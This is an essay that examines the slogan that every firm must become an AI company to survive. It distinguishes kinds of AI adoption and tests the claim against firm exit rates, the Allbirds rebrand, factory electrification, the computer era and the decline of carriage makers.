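# Must every firm become an AI company to survive?

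## The claim, and what "AI company" and "survive" mean

Technology executives, software vendors and management consultants often say that every firm must become an AI company or go out of business. The claim took roughly its present wording in the late 2010s and spread much further after chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public in 2022. They apply it to builders, banks, hospitals and farms as much as to software companies. Many add a story from business history, usually about the carriage makers that cars put out of work.

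Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, said in Stockholm on 15 October 2026 that "every single company will be an AI company eventually" (allAfrica's *Nigeria*, 2026). He had come for the launch of Sferical One, a Swedish supercomputer that runs on Nvidia chips. On the same visit he urged Europe to build the whole chain of AI technology, from data centres to chatbots, and said that Nvidia had invested $8 billion in Europe over the past year. In the quoted sentence he forecast a change, with no deadline beyond "eventually", but did not say that companies would close without it.

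Older versions of the claim also contain the threat. In *AI And The CEO*, Evans (2018) interviewed Norm Judah, then chief technology officer of Microsoft Services, Microsoft's consulting arm. Judah recalled that people in the industry "all used to say" that every company was a software company. He now thought that every company would be an AI company "in one form or another". Evans called this an existential challenge for chief executives, and Judah warned that if a firm held back, "somebody else is going to do it quickly before them".

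The comparison with electricity comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. From 2017 on he told audiences that AI was "the new electricity" and would change every industry as electricity had a century earlier. His *AI Transformation Playbook* (2018) turned this idea into five steps for chief executives: run a few pilot projects, build an in-house AI team, train staff widely, write a strategy, and explain the changes to investors, employees and customers. Ng put strategy fourth because he doubts that a firm with no experience of AI can write a sensible one. He also often pointed out that a shopping mall with a website is not an internet company, and he thought that adding a little machine learning does not make an ordinary firm an AI company.

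Messer (2026) made the claim more bluntly in August 2026, in *AI isn’t changing how companies work. It’s changing what a company is*. He described firms that have licences, pilots, an oversight committee and a chief AI officer but still work exactly as before, and he called this "decoration". He wrote that leaders can choose now to build a different company, but that the chance "will not remain open indefinitely".

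All of these people sell something that firms would need to buy if they followed the advice. Nvidia sells the chips. Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services, and Judah's division sold help with the organisational change that he thought mattered most. Ng founded Landing AI, which sells computer-vision software to manufacturers, and DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI for sales forecasting, and his column's main example of work that firms should abolish is the old-fashioned sales forecast.

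This doesn't make them wrong. Someone who expects AI to matter in every industry has a good reason to work in AI, so the belief may well have come before the business. But their motive is a reason to scrutinise the word "every". A vendor who warns a hundred firms and is right about thirty loses nothing by being wrong about the rest, but those seventy may have paid for a reorganisation they didn't need. Executives on the buying side have their own motive to repeat the slogan. Wahba (2026), in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, observed that companies from Walmart to United Airlines have advertised their use of AI to please Wall Street, and some have lifted their share prices this way.

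The advice is better supported at the end of 2026 than it was in 2018. The best AI models now write, analyse and program at a professional standard in many fields. They can also work as agents, carrying out jobs of many steps without a person directing each one, and in software they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their performance is uneven, and people still do nearly all physical work in unfamiliar places, such as a stranger's cellar.

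### Four kinds of "AI company"

Judah's own customer stories, which served as examples of becoming an AI company, describe three different kinds of change and show how loosely people use the term. As Evans relates them, the staffing company Adecco set up a new business, Yoss, that uses AI to match freelancers with jobs as short as a single day. Bühler, which makes grain-processing machines, built cameras and AI models into its rice sorters so they can spot grains with a toxic fungus under ultraviolet light and throw them out. The lift maker thyssenkrupp, whose story involves no AI, at least as Evans tells it, gave its technicians headsets that display engineering diagrams and connect them to a human expert, and then found that it could service other manufacturers' lifts too.

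It helps to separate four things that a firm might be.

An *AI user* buys AI tools and otherwise works as before. An *AI redesigner* reorganises its work, roles and decisions around what AI can do. An *AI product maker* sells its own goods or services with AI as an essential part. An *AI supplier* builds and sells AI models, AI computing or AI tools to other firms.

The categories are not sharply separated, especially using and redesigning. A rough test is to imagine that the AI stopped working tomorrow. An AI user would be inconvenienced for about a week and go back to the old way of working. An AI redesigner couldn't go back, because the people who worked the old way would have left or moved to other jobs and the old forms would be gone. An AI product maker would have to take a product off the market. An AI supplier's failure would also disrupt its customers.

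The table illustrates what each of the four senses would require of a plumbing contractor, a regional bank, a law firm and a carmaker.

| | AI user | AI redesigner | AI product maker | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing contractor | Buys software that answers the phone after hours and drafts quotes | Lets AI take the calls, judge the fault from a customer's photo, price the job and route the vans; needs one office worker where it had three | Sells leak monitoring in which AI reads the sensors | Builds dispatch software and sells it to other contractors |
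| Regional bank | Gives staff an assistant for letters and summaries | Lets AI assemble and draft every loan file; loan officers see only the difficult ones | Sells an assistant that moves customers' savings to better rates | Sells its fraud-detection models to other banks |
| Law firm | Lawyers search and draft with AI | Drops hourly billing for fixed fees; small senior teams check AI drafts that juniors used to write | Sells contract review that AI performs under the firm's name | Licenses its legal AI tools to rival firms |
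| Carmaker | Engineers use AI for code and drawings | Rebuilds design and testing around AI simulation, with fewer prototypes and different teams | Sells cars that drive themselves | Sells driving software to other carmakers |

All four firms could do what the first column describes this week for the price of a few subscriptions. Strictly speaking, a firm becomes an AI user when one clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up a letter. The bank may have become one decades ago, if you count the statistical models that banks used to score loan applicants as AI. In this sense Huang's forecast is very likely true, but it is almost no use to a manager. The tools may still be worth having (a contractor who stops missing calls at night will probably win some jobs), but a firm can use them without changing what kind of firm it is.

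The last column has the opposite problem. An AI supplier depends on customers that do not build their own AI, so if every firm became a supplier, most would have nobody to sell to. Supplying AI also takes capital and skills unrelated to plumbing or drafting wills. A plumbing contractor that writes dispatch software for other contractors has started a second business. That may be a good idea, but its rivals can stay in plumbing without doing the same.

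Carmaking is the hardest of the four cases because the product is changing, but a carmaker can still buy the AI it cannot make. During Huang's visit to Stockholm, Volvo Cars announced that it was expanding its partnership with Nvidia to improve the safety technology in its planned self-driving vehicles, allAfrica reported. Volvo would then make an AI product but depend on a supplier for the AI, much as carmakers have long bought tyres and brakes from specialists.

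The slogan is therefore both substantial and believable only if it means one of the two middle columns. Whether to become an AI product maker is an open question for the carmaker and perhaps for the law firm, but for the plumbing contractor it is a sideline. Redesign is the broader demand, and the one the more careful speakers mean. Ng's remark about the mall rules out mere use. So does Messer, who wants firms to question every requirement, remove unneeded steps, simplify what is left, and only then automate. In his sales example, a firm would stop asking its salespeople to type in predictions and stop holding the meetings in which managers haggle over the total. A system would estimate sales from what buyers do. In his view, a firm that used AI to write better slides for the same meeting would have missed the point.

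Even "redesign" covers changes of very different sizes. At the plumbing contractor, it changes the front office's work but leaves the plumbers' day much the same, while at the law firm it changes nearly everyone's work and how the firm charges.

The four senses also make a common mistake easier to catch. Someone reports that most firms now use AI (the first column) and concludes that a firm that has not rebuilt itself (the second column) is falling behind. Even if the figures on use are accurate, they are not evidence that those firms have redesigned anything or needed to.

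### Changing the name

In a fifth sense, a firm becomes an AI company by announcing that it is one. The label doesn't describe the firm's work, which need not change, but investors have sometimes paid well for it.

The best evidence comes from the internet boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 listed companies that changed to internet-style names, typically ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. They used an event study, subtracting the return investors would otherwise have expected from the actual return on each company's shares in the days around the announcement. The difference, called the abnormal return, is the part that the announcement can plausibly explain. It totaled about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and they found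 no sign that it faded afterwards.

They called the gain permanent, even though the companies had changed their names in 1998 and 1999, while the boom was still running. After the crash of mid-2000, two of them joined other co-authors in a second study, which found that companies had almost stopped adding ".com" and were hurrying to remove it. According to Rau's summary, investors now rewarded the removal. This reversal within two years suggests that share prices were responding to investors' mood rather than to changes in the companies' business.

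In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI company. It had gone public in 2021 and reached a peak value above $4 billion. Its sales then fell from $298 million in 2022 to $152 million in 2025, and by 14 April 2026 the market valued the company at about $21 million, according to Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day*. It had already agreed to sell the shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April it announced $50 million of financing, a new name, NewBird AI, and a plan to start renting out GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Wahba noted that the company had never sold an AI product and had no experience of running data centres. The shares closed 582 percent higher that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026). On a starting value of $21 million, that is a gain of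 roughly $120 million.

Most of it was gone within weeks. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and hired a chief executive who had run Denmark's centre for AI computing. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares rose by more than half in a morning before falling back.

Smartbird had one customer, although Constantin wrote that it had none yet. The company's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator, describes a purchase in April of about $2.8 million of servers with Nvidia chips, which the company leased to that customer for three years. Smartbird booked $2.8 million of revenue and $2.8 million of costs from the deal, leaving no gross profit. It should still profit over the life of the lease, as accounting rules spread a lender's profit over that period and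 the customer's payments should total about $3.7 million. But general and administrative expenses for the same quarter were $10.7 million. Investors had provided only $8.25 million of the financing, which by then was $100 million on paper, and they alone decide whether to provide the rest. The company warned that its AI business "may never generate meaningful revenue".

By the summer, Smartbird was a tiny AI supplier and had done more than change its name. But its shares had leapt in April, before any of this. Commentators at the time recalled the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation, a drinks maker that became Long Blockchain in 2017. Its shares also leapt, by 200 percent overnight according to Footwear Magazine and by 500 percent according to Wahba, and Nasdaq delisted them within months.

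### What counts as survival

Whether Allbirds survived depends on whether one means the corporation or its original business. The corporation, now called Smartbird, still exists. After the first quarter of 2026, it told investors that there was substantial doubt about its ability to carry on. Three months later it withdrew the warning, crediting the sale of the shoe business, new loans, $15.4 million from selling new shares, cost cuts and the AI plan itself. Many investors seem unlikely to have bought those shares in a failing shoe company, so the new name and plan probably helped keep the corporation going. However, the shoes now belong to a new owner, and the corporation no longer lives by making and selling them.

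Survival in the strict sense means continuing as a going concern, an accounting term for a business that can expect to keep operating and to pay its debts as they fall due. Under American rules, managers must judge this for the twelve months after they issue their accounts. People who talk of firms "dying" often include three other outcomes, which need separate names: acquisition, in which another firm takes over the business; shrinkage, in which the firm continues with far fewer sales or staff; and a change of business, in which it continues by doing something else. Allbirds survived by changing its business, and another firm acquired its shoe operation.

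The distinctions matter when someone counts the firms harmed by a new technology. An acquisition may rescue a failing firm, or it may be a success for the founders. A firm with a tenth of its former staff has survived, though most of its jobs are gone. And a plumber who retires at 66 and closes a profitable shop because no one in the family wants it counts as an exit in the statistics.

Firms also close all the time for ordinary reasons. About 8 percent of American firms with employees shut down in a normal year, according to the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics. New businesses are the most likely to close. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about a fifth of new establishments close within a year and about half within five. Large companies disappear too. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies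 between 1950 and 2009 and found that about half of any group had gone after ten years, or nearly 7 percent a year, regardless of industry or age. It counts a company as dead when it stops reporting sales, so many of these deaths are acquisitions.

These rates are the baseline for any claim that AI is putting firms out of business. In a trade with 1,000 established firms and an ordinary exit rate of 8 percent a year, about 80 will close in the first year and about 340 within five years, with or without AI. If 400 have closed after five years, only the extra 60 need a special explanation. Many owners of the other 340 would still sincerely blame AI if a newspaper interviewed them.

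The baseline also exposes a weakness in forecasts without a date. At the rate that Daepp and colleagues measured, only one listed company in eight is left after thirty years. Over a long enough period, firms are almost certain to disappear whether or not they become AI companies. To support the slogan, we would need evidence that firms that redesigned their work closed less often than firms of the same trade, age and size that did not, over the same years. Even that evidence would need careful interpretation, because healthy firms have more money and attention to give to redesign.

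### The argument in five premises

People who repeat the slogan seldom explain their reasoning, so the argument below is pieced together from what they say.

1. AI changes the cost or quality of most work.
2. The change is large enough to matter in the firm's own market.
3. The firm's rivals will obtain it.
4. Buying AI tools will not be enough to match them.
5. Firms that wait cannot catch up.

The conclusion is that the firm must reorganise itself around AI, and soon, or close.

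Premise 1 is about tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer. Premise 2 is about markets, and it does not follow from premise 1. AI might halve the cost of writing a plumber's quotes but hardly change the customer's bill, which is mostly labour and parts. For the slogan to apply to every firm, premise 2 must hold in every market, so the change must be large in plumbing as well as in banking and law.

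In premise 3, rivals include start-ups and firms entering from other industries, as well as firms already in the trade. Messer expects AI models to get cheaper and spread until almost anyone can rent a good one, which would make this premise easy to satisfy.

The premises so far would call only for buying the same tools as everyone else. Premise 4 adds that a firm must redesign itself around AI. Messer makes this point with the word "decoration", and Judah made it when he described to Evans the checklist his team went through with new clients. Only one category dealt with technical skill. The others dealt with strategy, culture and how the organisation worked, such as whether it tolerated quick failures or already based its decisions on data.

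Premise 5 adds the urgency. Without it, a firm could let others make the expensive mistakes and then copy whatever worked. A firm that starts late and earns a little less than its rivals from then on has still survived, so the slogan is true only if starting late makes a firm lose so many customers that it closes.

The first three premises concern AI and today's markets, so current evidence bears on them directly. The last two are harder to test because they concern the outcome of a long change that is still under way, so speakers turn to history. They cite electricity mainly to support premise 4, since on the usual account factories gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt around them. They cite the carriage makers to support premise 5, as firms that waited until it was too late.

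## What electricity required of the firms that used it

Ng compares AI with electricity, and economists consider both candidates for the term *general-purpose technology*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (1995), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip as their main examples. They gave three criteria: most industries can use the technology; it keeps improving for a long time, so users pay less and less for the same performance; and it prompts further inventions by the firms that use it.

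The third criterion creates feedback between suppliers and users. When electric motors get cheaper, it pays a toolmaker to design a lathe with a built-in motor. Once such lathes are on sale, more factories want motors, and motor makers have more reason to improve them. Neither side collects the full value of its own work. The toolmaker's design helps sell motors, for example, but the toolmaker earns nothing from those sales. Both sides may therefore invest too little, and the technology may spread slowly at first. Economists use the term *co-invention* for the changes in process, skills and organisation that users must devise to make a new technology pay.

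AI most clearly meets the criterion of improvement. Models can do far more than they could in 2022, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen steeply.

There is good evidence that office workers use AI for a wide range of tasks. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) sorted 8.7 million workplace ChatGPT messages from 973 organisations by task. Writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common, but people also used ChatGPT for planning, data analysis, law and finance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employed or paid all five researchers. They interpret the figures as evidence of a general-purpose technology "for knowledge work", a narrower claim than Ng's. All the organisations had bought ChatGPT, so the data provide little evidence about firms that had no use for it.

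It is too early to be sure whether AI meets one criterion, invention by users. The text ChatGPT produced for business customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold at firms that already had it at the start. Those firms evidently found more to do with it, but a firm can produce much more text without changing how it works. Chatterji and colleagues describe these customers as still learning to fit AI into their routines. They also cite work by Kim and Koning, who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms and have fewer layers of management. That looks like an early case of invention by users, and on balance AI probably qualifies.

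Calling a technology general-purpose doesn't show how much firms must change to use it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, complained that economists had given so many technologies this label that history hardly had room for them all. One list includes the laser, which most grocers now use at every checkout without having had to become laser companies. To learn what a general-purpose technology requires of firms, one has to look at what they did with it.

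### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Factory electrification is the standard case largely because of the economic historian Paul David, who used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which draws on the technical journals of the time, gives the fullest account of the engineering.

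In 1880 a typical American factory had a single source of power, a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned steel or iron shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, every machine stopped. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers that workers had to keep filled.

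Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. They began by putting a motor where the engine had been and keeping the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, and nothing changed on the factory floor. In the terms used for AI, the mill was a user. Its motors stood close to the steam engines they had replaced, and the owners could probably have gone back to steam without much trouble.

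From the 1890s some manufacturers used group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could stop one department while the others ran, and the departments no longer had to line up with a central shaft. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts.

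The next step, unit drive, put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them and, with the ceiling clear, run overhead cranes anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. David and Wright describe how the new plants of the 1920s took this furthest. They were often single-storey buildings, lightly built because the roof and walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting, with materials moving in a line from one end to the other.

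| How the factory drove its machines | When this was usual | Layout | Electric share of all drive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine or water wheel, with shafts and belts | Until the 1910s | Rows under the shafts | Under 5% in 1899 |
| Electric motor turning the same shafts | Early adopters, 1883 to the late 1890s | Unchanged | Under 5% in 1899 |
| One motor for each group of machines | Electrified plants, late 1890s to the First World War | Separate departments, placed more freely | 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 |
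| One motor on each machine | 1920s | In order of work, often on one storey | 78% in 1929 |

The percentages cover every kind of electric drive in use at the time. Nobody counted each system separately, so Devine dated them from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools.

The gains came mainly with the later steps because power was never a large part of a factory's costs. Fuel made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. Even at the top of both ranges, that lowers total cost by only 0.75 percent. Replacing the engine alone could not save much more, but moving the machines could reduce the labour of carrying things around and increase output from the same building.

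Before factories could reach that stage, toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. And many factories could not buy electricity until the power companies extended their lines.

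### How large the gains were

In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often gave them 20 or 30 percent more output from the same space, machines and workers. These reports may overstate the typical gain, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors and satisfied customers are more likely to report their results.

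Better evidence has appeared only recently. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used state records on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent. He compared each mill with itself before and after, which removes any lasting advantage in management or location. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10 percent relative to those that did not, well short of Crocker's figures. Among 1,140 plants in other industries that he could match between 1915 and 1920, the gain was about a quarter.

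Damron's results also support the idea that partial electrification achieved little. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water showed no clear advantage. This second comparison is weaker because it is between different mills, and the all-electric ones may have been newer or better run. The records also don't describe where the machines stood. Because the extra power and equipment explained only a small part of the gain, Damron inferred that owners had rearranged the machines.

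In American manufacturing as a whole, productivity growth jumped after the First World War. David and Wright found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most factories shared. Electricity was one possible cause, and changes in the labour market were another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices in general, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and keep steadier workers. By the estimates Damron cites, electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth.

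Economists still disagree about the delay. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries with different energy needs, in counties nearer to or farther from early hydroelectric plants, between 1890 and 1940. They found that output per worker rose quickly once electricity arrived, and that organisational change followed soon after. If they are right, the national figures rose slowly partly because electricity reached many places late, and factory owners adapted faster than is usually claimed. Either way, reorganisation accompanied the gains, as the slogan's fourth premise requires, though it is less certain that the gains took a long time to arrive.

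### Who became an electricity company

Almost none of these factories became electricity companies in the sense of selling electricity or electrical equipment. A cotton mill still sold cotton cloth, even after it had moved every loom and hired different workers. General Electric and Westinghouse made the motors and generators, and utilities such as Samuel Insull's Commonwealth Edison sold the power.

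A few firms sold products that needed electricity to work, much as AI product makers sell products that need AI. One was Hoover, an Ohio maker of leather harnesses and saddles, which began selling an inventor's electric suction sweeper in 1908. That was a good move for a harness maker, but a cotton mill had no need to start selling electrical goods.

Many factories generated their own electricity for a time. In 1909, plants' own generators powered 64 percent of the motor capacity in manufacturing. Ten years later, as Devine records, 57 percent ran on electricity bought from utilities. Large steam turbines had made central power stations much cheaper, and longer transmission lines brought their power to more customers. Once a factory could buy electricity nearby on good terms, it had less reason to own a generator, and it could give up the generator without changing its new layout.

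Electricity suppliers had good reason to help their customers reorganise, because a factory that used electricity well would buy more of it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to plan and install them free of charge, and its sales department employed engineers to do this. Its advice was self-interested but probably sound for many of its customers. Judah's division at Microsoft later did much the same work for AI, though for a fee.

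### Whether slow adopters failed

The fifth premise is that firms which wait cannot catch up. If this was true of electricity, factories that electrified late should have closed more often than similar factories that electrified early. There is little evidence on this, and there seems to be no study that compares how often early and late adopters closed. The plant-level records of the American manufacturing census no longer exist for the main years of electrification, and Damron's study of the North Carolina mills covers productivity and adoption rather than closure.

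Some factories survived for decades with old equipment. In 1929, 46 years after the first motors, more than a fifth of the power that drove American factory machinery was still not electric. Devine heard from a man who had worked at a shoe factory in Maine where one motor turned the old overhead shafts until 1962. Such cases prove that delay was not always fatal, but they can't be used to estimate how often it was, because they leave out the factories that closed early.

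Owners often had good reasons to wait. David and Wright point out that replacing a plant that still worked was frequently unprofitable. In North Carolina, water-powered mills, which cost little to run, were slower to electrify than steam-powered ones. In the state's other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Damron also found that a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it electrified, so the late adopters were not simply the badly run mills.

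By contrast, the great majority of new mills after 1915 opened with electricity. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, only 19 did without it, and several of those had an obvious reason, since three had bought an existing factory and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Electricity therefore spread partly because old mills converted and partly because new ones opened. However, a new mill may belong to an old company, so a firm that closes its steam mill and builds an electric one elsewhere has still survived.

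In 1929 bought electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41 percent in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was in steep decline. These figures are only weak evidence that mills failed because they were slow to adopt electricity. Southern mills also paid much lower wages, which would have drawn the industry south in any case, and some Massachusetts mills generated their own electricity, so the state's figure understates how much they used.

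British factories electrified later than American ones, mainly because Britain was slow to build large power stations and a national grid. David and Wright report that British factories had reached about the same level of electrification by the end of the 1930s. They could copy methods that Americans had needed decades to work out. Their productivity grew more slowly than America's had in the 1920s, which David and Wright attribute partly to weaker training and management. Britain's experience suggests that late starters could learn to use the technology, but it doesn't show that any particular firm could survive starting late, since a country can catch up after some of its firms have closed.

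In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe proposed that old plants survived because managers and workers knew how to get the best out of them, and that knowledge would have been worth little in a plant of a new design. Keeping the old plant could therefore be the better choice for years, even when the new design was superior. Their mathematical model of this idea reproduced both the slow spread of electricity and the delay in growth. The explanation is thus consistent with the national figures, but the model does not show which firms closed. In a later version, *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), they concluded that other technologies would follow the same slow path only where firms had already built up a great deal of knowledge about the technology being replaced.

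The closest plant-level evidence on new and old firms comes from the earlier change from water power to steam. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses census records of American flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills were to have switched to it. The paper estimates that switching cost about two months' revenue, nearly all of it money already spent on dams, millponds and other waterworks that the owner could not easily sell. It also estimates that existing mills lost value overall when steam arrived, because new competitors hurt them more than the chance to switch helped.

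This supports the slogan better than anything in the electrification record, since a new technology did harm incumbents that were slow to adopt it. But small new mills kept opening with water power throughout the period, because a steam engine was expensive to install and run even for a mill that ground little flour. Mills also opened and closed so often that only 2 percent of those working in 1880 had existed in 1850, so the closure of an old water mill doesn't show that water power was the cause.

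### Computers and the reorganisation around them

The same question came up with computers, and this time economists had records of individual firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, in *Beyond Computation* (2000), described a maker of medical products they called MacroMed. It bought computer-controlled machines so that it could switch quickly between products. It also abolished piece rates and gave workers more say over scheduling. But the workers had learned on the old equipment that a good operator avoids stopping the machine to change products, and they ran the new machines in much the same way. The managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young, hand-picked staff. The results were so good that the managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

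Brynjolfsson and Hitt found a similar pattern in their statistical work on large American firms. Firms that combined heavy spending on computers with more teamwork and local decision-making were more productive than firms that did neither, and firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off. Because reorganisation costs money before it brings any in, measured productivity may fall before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Such comparisons can be misleading, because a well-managed firm may buy good computers, organise its work well and be productive for some other reason.

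Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen reduced that problem in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) by comparing workplaces in Britain before and after takeovers. Workplaces taken over by American multinationals began to get more out of their computers, while those taken over by other multinationals did not. All of them could buy the same machines. The researchers traced most of the American advantage to how firms hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. This is strong evidence that the return on computers depended on management, although it does not show that firms with weaker management closed.

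Some users, however, did very well by building their own systems. Walmart is the best-known example. By 1987 it had a private satellite network linking its stores, and in 1991 it launched Retail Link, which let suppliers see how their goods were selling. Its rival Kmart announced in 2000 that it would spend $1.4 billion on information technology, and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2002. A defender of the slogan could fairly say that Walmart behaved like a technology company and that Kmart started too late.

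Walmart did more than use bought tools, but it built its systems to run its own shops, much as early factories ran generators to drive their own looms. It still made its money by selling groceries and household goods. The systems were worth building partly because Walmart also had warehouses that moved goods from one lorry to another with little storage in between, and prices low enough to keep those lorries full. Kmart had other troubles too, including shabby stores and a price war it could not afford. Building made sense for Walmart in the 1980s because no one sold what it needed. Once suppliers sell a good version to everybody, the case for building is weaker, as the writer Nicholas Carr argued about information technology in general.

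The evidence from retail is less reassuring about survival. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American shops in the 1990s, when chains were investing heavily in such systems, and found that nearly all the growth in retail productivity came from more productive shops opening and much less productive ones closing. The shops that closed were often independents, and the new ones often belonged to national chains. So a redesign by some firms can help to drive others out within about a decade. It is much less clear that the independents could have saved themselves by redesigning around computers. Many bought scanners and stock-control software, but each still had one shop, no warehouses and little power to bargain with suppliers.

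## From carriages to cars: which firms survived

The familiar story is that carriage makers thought the car was a fad, kept making buggies, and closed when people stopped buying them. Nobody has traced every firm in the trade, but historians and economists have collected enough data to check much of the story.

About 13,000 American businesses made wagons and carriages in 1890, according to Thomas Kinney, a historian of the trade. Randall Stross, a business professor, reported the figure in a 2010 New York Times column, and Techdirt's *Buggy Whips Not The Perfect Analogy Of Businesses Disrupted By Innovation?* quotes it. Kinney probably counted many small shops that earned most of their money from repairs. The Census Bureau's *The Carriage and Wagon Industry* leaves out most of these shops and lists only 5,111 establishments for 1889. Studebaker Brothers of South Bend, Indiana, a much larger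 firm, was making a hundred wagons a day in 1880, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Kinney's history.

Demand for horse-drawn vehicles lasted well into the age of the car. The table below combines counts from the Census Bureau's *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922) with an index of physical output (1899 = 100) from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

| American carriage and wagon trade | 1899 | 1904 | 1909 | 1914 | 1919 |
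|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishments | 6,792 | 5,588 | 5,492 | 5,057 | 2,544 |
| Wage earners | 73,812 | 77,882 | 69,928 | 52,391 | 24,682 |
| Output | 100 | 106 | 101 | 85 | 49 |

American firms began selling cars in 1895, yet the carriage trade produced slightly more in 1909 than in 1899. Its output then fell quickly, to 14 by 1921, admittedly a year of deep recession, and to below 8 by 1929. The Carriage Builders' National Association met for the last time in 1926.

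The number of businesses did not follow sales closely. About 1,200 establishments disappeared between 1899 and 1904, when output was rising and very few people owned a car. Larger factories were probably taking work from small shops, though the census may also have changed which shops it counted. The number of establishments then halved between 1914 and 1919. At today's ordinary exit rate of 8 percent a year, a third of them would have closed in that time anyway. Much of the decline may therefore have happened because people stopped opening new shops to replace the ones that closed.

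Not all the missing firms had closed. The Census Bureau noted in its report for 1909 that "many" carriage establishments had turned wholly or partly to automobiles, and that it had moved them to that industry's figures. Of the 2,544 establishments still counted in the carriage industry in 1919, 1,156 did only repairs. Some of those had presumably made vehicles a few years before.

### How many became car makers

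In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), the economist Steven Klepper identified 725 firms that sold cars to the American public between 1895 and 1966 and sorted them by origin. Of these, 120 were diversifying entrants, which already had a business in another industry. Another 108 were new firms whose founders had headed a company in a related industry. A further 145 were spin-offs, started by people who had worked for or founded an earlier car company. The founders of the other 352 had no such background, and many were investors or had held junior jobs in related trades.

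The 120 diversifying entrants included makers of bicycles and engines as well as carriages. Even if all 120 had been carriage makers, fewer than 1 percent of Kinney's 13,000 businesses would have entered car making under their own names, or a little over 2 percent of the businesses in the narrower census count.

That figure greatly understates how many carriage firms went into the motor trade. Klepper counted a firm as a diversifying entrant only if it sold complete cars of its own under exactly the name it had used before. He therefore left out carriage makers that built car bodies, supplied axles, or sold and repaired other firms' cars, which were easier businesses for them to enter.

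People moved into car making more readily than firms did. In *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, Cabral, Wang and Xu (2013) found that 52 percent of 771 American car makers had a founder with experience in a related industry such as carriages. This share is much higher than Klepper's because they counted former employees as well as former heads of firms. They also found that regions with more carriage workers had more new car companies, even after allowing for population, income and local supplies of materials such as iron and timber. They found no such effect for shipbuilding. The carriage trade evidently supplied many of the car industry's founders.

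### Which of the car makers lasted

Car making was crowded at first. In 1907 alone, 82 firms entered. The number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941. Only about 6 percent of all entrants left through a merger with another car firm or a takeover by one, so most stopped making cars. Some firms could do this and stay in business. For example, a wagon maker that built cars for three years and then went back to wagons counts as an exit.

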